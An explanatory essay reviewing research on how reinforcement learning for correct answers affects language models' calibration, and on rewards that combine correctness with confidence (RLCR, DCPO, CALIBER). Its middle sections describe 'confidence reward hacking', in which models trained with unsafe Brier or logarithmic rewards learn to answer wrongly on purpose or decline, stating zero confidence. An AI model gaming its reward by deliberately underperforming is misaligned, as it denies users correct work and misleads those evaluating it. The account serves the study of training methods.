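When developers want a model to get better at mathematics or programming, they usually reward it only for right answers. Many researchers believe this makes models overconfident. An early example is GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after the training that followed, according to OpenAI's 2023 report. Later experiments measured accuracy, calibration and discrimination separately, and their results are more mixed than this belief suggests.

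### Why pretraining produces calibrated probabilities

In pretraining, the loss for each token is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that one word follows a certain piece of text 70% of the time and another word follows it 30% of the time. If the model gives the first word probability q, its average loss is

−0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

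With natural logarithms, the expected loss is 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1. It is lowest at q = 0.7, the true frequency, so the loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that training should not leave a model giving too much probability to its most probable responses as a group, because scaling those probabilities down by one factor would reduce the loss. This assumes the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The argument guarantees only a weak form of calibration, which even a model that gave every response the same probability would satisfy.

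A calibrated model can still make many mistakes. Kalai and colleagues prove that on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate is roughly equal to or higher than the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Pretraining scores individual tokens, but users care whether the whole answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested calibration at the level of meaning by sampling a model's answers and measuring how far they agreed in substance. Pretrained models were well calibrated on open questions, but both reinforcement learning to follow instructions and step-by-step reasoning broke the calibration. The paper's theory predicts calibration when a model can easily predict the distribution of its answers before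 it starts writing, which is harder when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet. Reasoning may therefore contribute to a model's poor calibration, whatever reward its developers used.

### Why a reward for correctness does not

Correctness-only reinforcement learning gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer a reward of 0. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that this reward provides no calibration signal.

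Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers, and on each one the evidence gives the first answer a 70% chance of being right. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its average reward is

0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4 × q

This is a straight line, so the best value of q is 1. A model that kept q at 0.7 would be right 58% of the time, and its output probabilities would be perfectly calibrated. At q = 1, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model assigns a probability of 100% to every answer it gives. ECE rises from 0 to 0.30, and AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.50. The model is more accurate because it always chooses the likelier answer, but its output probabilities no longer show how much likelier that answer was.

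GRPO moves a model towards this point in small steps. It scores each answer in a group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer scores 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training makes all six right answers more probable. The pressure stops only when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, because every score is then zero.

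Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a related result for a single question. The expected reward is the total probability that the model gives to right responses:

expected reward = Σ π(y), summed over all right responses y

Here π(y) is the probability of producing the complete response y. The sum cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if wrong responses have zero probability. Ma and colleagues conclude that the best solution puts all the probability on one response, but their full proof shows only that it puts all the probability on correct responses, since any spread among them earns the same reward. The difference matters little for confidence when a question has only one correct final answer, because that answer's total probability is 1 either way.

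A model that reached this optimum would be completely confident and always right, so the proof doesn't show that the model becomes overconfident. To explain overconfidence, Ma and colleagues argue that a model's probabilities change smoothly between similar questions, even though the right answer can change abruptly. A model that is nearly certain about a practised problem may therefore be nearly certain of a wrong answer to a variation of it.

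### Evaluations that reward guessing

Developers also compare finished models by accuracy, which Kalai and colleagues argue encourages guessing. Most evaluations score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Some answer always has a chance of being right, so declining to answer never gives the best expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular evaluations, and only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

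They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Standard question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Standard question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

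On the standard questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. Its lead disappears when both models are told to guess. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini declines some questions it could have answered correctly, along with many more it would have got wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much an error costs. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and no answer earns 0, a model with probability p of being right should answer only when

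p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 received the scoring rule with each question. They declined more questions as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

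As a simple safeguard, the four models also answered each question twice and declined if the answers disagreed. On standard questions, this cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But with a one-point penalty for errors, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

This is good evidence about what evaluations reward, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules. Their argument also concerns whether a model answers, not how confident it is. As they note, a model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated. The incentive to guess can explain why models rarely say "I don't know", but not why they attach high percentages to their guesses.

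### What happened to calibration and discrimination

Two studies trained models for correctness alone, as baselines for methods that also reward accurate confidence. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested it on five sets of competition and school maths problems. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on maths and the other on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the HotpotQA questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. The table gives results before and after training.

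| Study and training | Test | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, maths | Maths | Output probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Ma, maths | Maths | Stated | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Damani, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Stated | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani, HotpotQA | Six other sets | Stated | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
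| Damani, maths | Maths | Stated | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Damani, maths | Five other sets | Stated | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in all four rows for the kind of question the models were trained on, and rose only on other kinds of question. If "harms calibration" means that ECE rises, the claim is therefore false for the kind of question used in training.

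The HotpotQA model shows why. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every group of answers, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. On that assumption, the model's average stated confidence on HotpotQA was about 93% before training (39.7 accuracy + 53 ECE) and about 100% afterwards (63 + 37). Its confidence seems to have risen by the same amount on the six other sets, also from about 93% to about 100%. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 23 percentage points, more than confidence did, so ECE fell. On the other sets, accuracy hardly changed, so ECE rose.

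The trained model's Brier scores, 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere, match its error rates, as they would for a model that gave 100% confidence every time. Such a model has no discrimination, and its ECE equals its error rate, so any gain in accuracy also makes it look better calibrated. People who practise word pairs tend to become underconfident because their estimates lag behind their recall, but the trained model's confidence rose even where its accuracy did not.

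Ma and colleagues do report signs of growing overconfidence. On one competition exam, the average output probability rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Over the five test sets, a measure of overconfidence that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula, this measure can't exceed ECE, because it sums only some of the same terms. Yet ECE after training was 0.248. They may have averaged over the overconfident answers alone, in which case the measure can rise while ECE, the average error over all answers, falls. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

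When the training was repeated with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was an exam on which Llama's accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 5.0%.

### Whether discrimination gets worse

AUROC fell in every row of the table, which is a more serious problem because relabelling confidence can't restore it. In Ma's experiment, it fell on all five maths sets with stated confidence and on four of the five with output probabilities, even though AUROC usually rises as people or models get better at a task. Two of the sets, however, are exams of only 30 problems each.

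The same study found the opposite for programming. After correctness-only training on code, AUROC rose on all three test sets, from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788 and from 0.802 to 0.821. Better performance may account for some of the rise, but the results still rule out any general claim that rewarding right answers damages discrimination.

A lower AUROC does not prove that a model has lost information, because the model may have learned to avoid the errors it could detect. A model's stated confidence can also become useless while other signals remain informative. Damani and colleagues asked their trained models to state their confidence as a percentage, which the models had never been trained to do, and compared it with two other signals from the same models.

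| Source of confidence after training | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.55 | 0.65 |

In each case, at least one signal separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated percentage did. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities were still far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but they tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Damani and colleagues did not report these signals for the untrained model, so we can't tell whether training strengthened or weakened them. Asking the trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a percentage reduced ECE on HotpotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

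Ma and colleagues argue that correctness-only training distorts a model's internal representations. They fitted a small neural network to predict correctness from the trained model's token probabilities. It reached an AUROC of only 0.575, while the language model's own output probability reached 0.749 on the same problems. That output probability is a simple summary of the kind of information the network received, so the network's low score is better evidence of a poor network than of information lost by the language model.

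### Supervised, preference and reinforcement training compared

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Each method was used to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on the same data, which had 5,000 examples from each of seven tasks, including classification, school mathematics and trivia.

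For open questions, the researchers followed up by asking the model "Is this answer correct?" and calculated confidence as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For classification, they used the probability of the chosen label. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
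| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but their averages only partly support this. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell under both methods, which is an improvement. AUROC fell only under DPO, and much of that drop came from school mathematics, where it went from 0.773 to 0.629. In the DPO pairs for maths and trivia, the rejected response was an empty string. Such pairs train a model to answer rather than return nothing, but give it no information about which answers are wrong.

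Supervised fine-tuning clearly did best because of how it used the training data. All three copies were also trained on the follow-up question, with the right verdict as the target. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and q the probability the model gives to "yes". Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, and the expected loss is lowest when q equals p. GRPO rewarded only right verdicts, so the expected reward is highest when q is 1 if p is above one half, and 0 if p is below it.

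The models' confidence on trivia questions follows this pattern closely. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups.

| Group, from least to most confident | Supervised: confidence | Supervised: accuracy | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12% | 5% | 0% | 14% |
| 3rd | 23% | 15% | 0% | 17% |
| 5th | 46% | 44% | 1% | 44% |
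| 6th | 64% | 64% | 96% | 67% |
| 8th | 86% | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| 10th | 94% | 98% | 100% | 96% |

The GRPO model was overconfident in its better answers but severely underconfident in its worse ones, giving a confidence of about 1% to answers that were right 44% of the time. A right-or-wrong reward for verdicts had pushed its confidence towards the extremes. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well, and AUROC on these questions rose from 0.829 to 0.869.

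The experiment is therefore a better test of how to train confidence than of how ordinary training for right answers affects it. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning before the study, so the GRPO copy shows only the effect of adding more. The supervised copy shows that fairly short training can repair poor calibration with little loss of accuracy, which fell by 1.7 percentage points on trivia and rose on most other tasks. Avoiding a large loss on the maths problems depended on training the model on its own correct solutions. When the researchers used the dataset's solutions instead, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

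*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the model overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. According to the paper, GRPO cannot easily correct this overconfidence because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces. By the time the model has finished reasoning, it nearly always gives its chosen answer a high probability, so there are very few low-confidence answers to strengthen.

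Supervised training is not a reliable way to improve discrimination, however. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used it to train models' stated confidence. ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.142 on familiar kinds of task and from 0.469 to 0.255 on unfamiliar ones. But AUROC also fell on the unfamiliar tasks, from 0.657 to 0.612. The models had learned to state lower confidence, which brought their average confidence closer to their accuracy but made it slightly harder to tell their errors from their correct answers by the confidence they stated.

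### Equal accuracy from different sources

Training for correct answers changes accuracy and confidence together, so it is hard to tell how much one depends on the other. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* instead makes models less competent in several ways and observes their confidence. It uses smaller models, damages part of a model's memory, cuts its reasoning short, or stores its weights with less precision (quantisation). It also tests models that can draw their answers from evidence supplied with the question.

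The study found that models with equal accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence, depending on how they had reached that accuracy, so confidence does not simply follow ability. Partial or outdated memory produced much stronger overconfidence than either complete ignorance or reliance on supplied evidence. The study also found narrow ranges of damage in which a model had lost much of its ability but remained highly confident.

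Cheang and colleagues found that a model's activations look much the same when it recalls a false association as when it recalls a fact. A model with a damaged memory may still recognise a name and produce an answer. Lowering the model's confidence by a fixed amount on every answer would make it too cautious about answers based on evidence in its context, while leaving it too confident in answers drawn from partial memory.

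## Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward a model for stating its confidence honestly. Researchers have therefore added a reward for accurate confidence, hoping to improve both the answers and the stated confidence. However, some ways of combining the two rewards let a model earn more by answering wrongly.

### When wrong answers pay

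Suppose the reward is simply minus the Brier score. A response with stated confidence q then earns −(1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. A model with probability p of being right does best by stating q = p, which earns an average of

−p × (1 − p)² − (1 − p) × p² = −p(1 − p)

If a model is rewarded only by the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses 0.16 on average, even when the model honestly states 80% confidence. The model would lose nothing by replying with nonsense and stating 0% confidence. When stated confidence is accurate, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores as well as one that is certain to be right, and better than any answer that might be either.

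Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call the use of this loophole confidence reward hacking. The model learns to give wrong answers with low confidence because they earn the reward for accurate confidence. The model need not intend this, since reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded responses more probable.

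Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding one point for a right answer. The average reward for an honest response becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This always grows with p, so a better answer earns more. The size of the bonus relative to the Brier term matters, though. If the Brier term counts double, the average is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half.

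| Chance of being right | Brier term alone | Correctness plus Brier term | Correctness plus double Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the Brier term is doubled, a model with a 40% chance of being right earns a higher expected reward by replying with nonsense and 0% confidence than by giving its best answer with honest confidence. With a weight of k on the Brier term, deliberate error is the better strategy whenever the model's chance of being right is below (k − 1)/k, which is 75% for k = 4.

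The yes-or-no reward that Park and colleagues used has a milder version of this problem. A model that feigns ignorance, by answering wrongly and saying "no", never earns more than one that makes an honest attempt. But when p is below 1/2, it earns just as much, so the reward doesn't discourage feigning ignorance in that range.

### A test for safe rewards

Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Suppose that honest confidence always has the best expected reward. As a model's chance of being right increases, its expected reward then grows at the rate

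f(p) − g(p)

An increase in p makes the model more likely to receive f instead of g. It also changes the best confidence to state, but for a very small increase this has no further effect on the expected reward, because the stated confidence was already the best one.

A model therefore gains by answering better as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that checking this at the lowest confidence is enough, because the gap between the two rewards can't shrink as confidence rises. With one point for correctness and a single Brier term, right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence, so the reward only just passes. With a double Brier term, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0, so the reward fails.

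Damani and colleagues had already proved this condition for rewards that add a fixed bonus to a proper scoring rule. The condition rules out the logarithmic score, which is also proper but penalises a right answer by −log q. That penalty grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite bonus can make up for it. With a bonus of one point, a model can expect a higher reward from answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

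They tested this with a simple guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, or it could reply "−1", which was always wrong. With the Brier term in the reward, it was right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic score instead, it learned to reply "−1" with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. But the same logarithmic reward caused no collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, so a model doesn't always learn to answer wrongly when the reward gives it an incentive to.

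Safe rewards are also closely related to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and we treat this as answering at every threshold below c and declining at every threshold above it. If we weight all thresholds equally, a right answer earns c on average and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). Tan and colleagues prove that the average is safe whatever weights the thresholds are given. Weighting each threshold in proportion to 1 − t, which favors low thresholds, gives the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

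### Training on safe and unsafe rewards

Tan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on two sets of maths problems and on HotpotQA. In one version of HotpotQA they removed two paragraphs at random, which made a question harder if the answer depended on them. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Reward | Deliberate error pays below | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, hard |
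|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier term alone | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 65% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus double Brier term | 50% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus Brier term | Never | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Equal average over thresholds | Never | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

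The Brier term alone destroyed accuracy everywhere, as expected from the arithmetic. On HotpotQA with gaps, the double Brier term reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The logarithmic score, which has a higher break-even point, reduced accuracy more. On the original HotpotQA, where the correctness-only model was right 66% of the time, neither unsafe reward lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

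The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. On DeepMath, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to zero even on easy problems, some of which the model could presumably have solved more than half the time. Once a model stops trying, it produces no right answers for training to reward, so giving up on hard problems may have spread to easier ones. But on the hard BigMath problems, the double Brier term barely lowered accuracy, although the model got only a third of them right.

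Results also varied across other models. Qwen3-4B showed no sign of hacking on DeepMath under either unsafe reward. On HotpotQA, Gemma 4 E2B kept its accuracy with the logarithmic score but lost accuracy with the double Brier term.

When models answered wrongly on purpose, they often did so by saying that they did not know. Before training, Qwen3-4B declined to answer 27% of the hardest questions in HotpotQA with gaps. It declined 6% after correctness-only training, 25% with the single Brier term and 53% with the double one. With the single term, which is the safe reward, the model therefore declined about as often as before training, and its accuracy was about two percentage points lower than with correctness-only training. Many of these questions lack the necessary evidence, so a user might prefer the model that declines more often, but the experiment counted every refusal as a wrong answer.

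Training with a safe reward can still fail. In some runs, including one with the single Brier term, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence settled near 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. It once explained that a source directly supported its answer, which was correct, but gave a confidence of 10. The researchers think it had mistaken the scale for one from 0 to 10. When they repeated these runs, the problem mostly did not recur. They left the faulty runs out of their main results.

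### A safe reward that lowered accuracy

The equal average over thresholds is safe by the test above, yet on DeepMath it lowered accuracy from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy problems, from 39.4% to 22.6% on medium ones, and from 41.9% to 29.2% on hard ones. Deliberate errors cannot explain these drops, because they never increase the reward.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the reward slows learning. The model starts out overconfident, and such rewards penalise overconfidence heavily, so training favours less confident responses. Those responses are less often correct, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from. Accuracy did rise more slowly during training. The runs lasted about 500 steps, so we don't know whether the model would eventually have caught up.

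The size of the incentive may also matter. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the average reward under correctness-only training, 0.03 with the single Brier term and 0.016 with the equal average. Going from 80% to 90% adds 0.10, 0.17 and 0.19 respectively. Even safe rewards for honest confidence therefore give a model little incentive to improve on problems it rarely solves. This cannot be the full explanation, because the equal average did no such damage on hard BigMath problems.

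A developer can also choose whether a safe reward penalises overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues ordered eight safe rewards from the most lenient towards overconfidence to the strictest, with correctness-only training at the lenient end. The trained models' errors mostly shifted from overconfidence towards underconfidence in the same order. More lenient rewards tended to preserve accuracy, while stricter ones improved calibration up to a point.

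### One reward for the whole response

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyzes what might be wrong with it, and states its confidence. The whole response receives one point if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong, minus the Brier term in either case.

Their theorem shows that whatever answer the model gives, honest confidence earns the most reward, and that among honest responses, the answer most likely to be right earns the most. The best possible response is therefore optimal for both accuracy and calibration. The table compares models trained with this reward to models trained for correctness alone, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B.

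| Training questions | Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
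| Maths | Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other sets | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Five other sets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the kind of question used for training. Discrimination improved as well as calibration, so the model had not merely learned to state lower confidence. Discrimination improved less in other models. On HotpotQA, AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58 with OLMo-2-7B and from 0.53 to 0.58 with Qwen3-8B.

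The written analysis contributed less than the reward. When the researchers told the trained model to skip it, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, accuracy stayed at about 62%, and the responses were less than half as long.

The trained model's confidence in different answers to the same question was fairly coherent. Only one answer can be right, so these confidences should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA the sums clustered around 1, but on unfamiliar questions they often exceeded it. Weighting each answer's vote by its confidence also picked the right answer more often than a simple majority vote did, so the improved confidence estimates could be used to raise accuracy.

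A formatting fault caused one apparent trade-off. In a variant for maths, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 written analyses of its solutions. This improved AUROC on maths to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer while reasoning, then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to do this on non-maths questions raised accuracy to 49.8%.

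### Whether the two aims conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration do conflict during training. They consider many responses to one question and assume that the model is overconfident on average and that its right responses tend to have higher confidence. They then compare the change to the model that would raise accuracy fastest with the change that would reduce miscalibration fastest. Measured in a suitable way, the overlap between the two directions is

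−(slope of the calibration loss) × Cov(correctness, confidence)

The slope is positive when the model is overconfident, and the covariance is positive by assumption, so the overlap is negative, which means the directions partly oppose each other.

For example, suppose a model is right in half its attempts at a question, with a confidence of 0.9 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. Its average confidence of 0.8 is too high. One way to lower the average is to give the 0.7-confidence answers more often, but those answers are wrong.

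Both theorems can be true because Damani and colleagues describe the shared optimum, while Ma and colleagues describe the training steps toward it. At the optimum, confidence equals the chance of being right, so the model is no longer overconfident and the two aims no longer conflict. Before then, a small step that helps one aim can still set back the other. The conflict is also only partial, because the model in the example could keep its answers and state lower confidence in them, which would improve calibration without affecting accuracy.

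The conflict result is weaker than it looks, because the proof treats the model's accuracy as fixed when it calculates how to reduce miscalibration. If training raises the share of right responses in the example from 50% to 60%, average confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.82. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.30 to 0.32 when measured against the old accuracy, but shrinks to 0.22 when measured against the new accuracy. More generally, for an overconfident model on a single question, moving one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by one point and average confidence by at most one point, so the gap cannot grow.

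The theorem also compares average confidence with average accuracy, whereas RLCR scores each response against its own result. If the responses in the example were scored separately, the Brier term would be −0.01 for the right ones and −0.49 for the wrong ones, so the term would favour the right answers too, even though the model is overconfident.

RLCR could still interfere with learning in another way. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, the model learns nothing from them under correctness-only training. But RLCR rewards the least confident attempts, which strengthens everything in them, including any reasoning that stopped early. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation for slow learning on DeepMath.

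### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy. On AIME24, a competition exam with only 30 problems, Qwen3-8B scored 40.0% after correctness-only training and 32.8% with RLCR, a difference of about two problems per attempt. The average over five maths tests fell much less, from 57.4% to 56.5%, and RLCR did better on three of the five.

The proposed alternative, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens for being close to a target. The target is the average of the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the share of the group's answers that were right. If six of eight answers are right, the target is 87.5% after a right answer and 37.5% after a wrong one. The same weights still produce both parts, so training the confidence could in principle change the answers.

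| Model | Test questions | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Five maths sets | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Three programming sets | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Five maths sets | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Five maths sets | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% |

DCPO's advantage over correctness-only training in the top row is misleading. The correctness-only model scored 57.4% when asked to state its confidence but 60.4% when it only had to answer, which is almost the same as DCPO. The other rows are better evidence that RLCR can lower accuracy by several percentage points and that separate rewards avoid most of the loss.

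DCPO was also slightly better calibrated than RLCR on the five maths sets, with an ECE of 0.128 compared with 0.139. The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| Version of DCPO | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Target without the individual answer's result | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Target without the group's results | 58.7% | 0.138 |
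| No separation between answer and confidence | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Confidence trained off-policy | 56.3% | 0.223 |

Removing the separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and doubled ECE. This shows that separation matters for DCPO's reward, but not that every shared reward performs as badly. RLCR, which also lacks the separation, reached an ECE of 0.139 on the same tests.

DCPO measures the distance between confidence and target by absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. On the question with six right answers out of eight, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would be honest to state 75% confidence. But it would get the most reward by always stating 87.5%, because that is the target three times out of four. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to honest confidence, but the proof assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover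 the reward they used. Their good calibration results are experimental, and the proof doesn't guarantee them.

Damani and colleagues also tried separate training, with a less favourable result. They took a model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier term only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, whereas it fell to zero when they applied the same term to the whole response, so separation protected the answers. ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR, so the training did not teach the model to tell right answers from wrong ones.

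Ma and colleagues trained answers and confidence in the same run, while Damani and colleagues trained for correctness alone first and added confidence training afterwards. Damani and colleagues suspect that the first stage left too little variety in their model's responses, making it a poor starting point for the second.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can state its confidence before it starts reasoning or after it has answered. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two estimate different things. Before reasoning, the model can judge only how likely it is to solve the problem, while afterwards it can judge the answer it has produced.

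Their method, also called CALIBER, trains the model to give both an early and a later confidence estimate. It compares the early estimate with the share of correct answers in a group of attempts at the same question, and the later one with whether that particular answer was correct. Both comparisons use squared error, and the model also earns a point for a correct answer. The early estimate was hard to train alongside the rest because its reward varied little between attempts at the same question and the other rewards outweighed it. The researchers therefore trained it alone at the start.

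The experiments compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, using the same data and algorithm throughout. None of the methods separated the tokens, so the DCPO version keeps only its mixed target. The results below are for new problems from the maths set used in training.

| Method | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
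| Correctness only | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| DCPO's target | 78.9% | 0.059 | 0.780 | 81.7% | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Early confidence only | 80.1% | 0.070 | 0.681 | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |

These results suggest that the two aims do not seriously conflict. Every method trained answers and confidence together, and none lost more than 1.6 percentage points of accuracy compared with correctness-only training. CALIBER's loss of 0.9 points on the smaller model may even come from its schedule, which devoted 400 of the 500 training steps to the early estimate alone. The calibration figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because the researchers chose each model's reported checkpoint by its ECE and AUROC on these same problems.

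The larger model with only early confidence behaves like respondent A. Its ECE of 0.023 is among the best in the table, but its AUROC of 0.508 shows that its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

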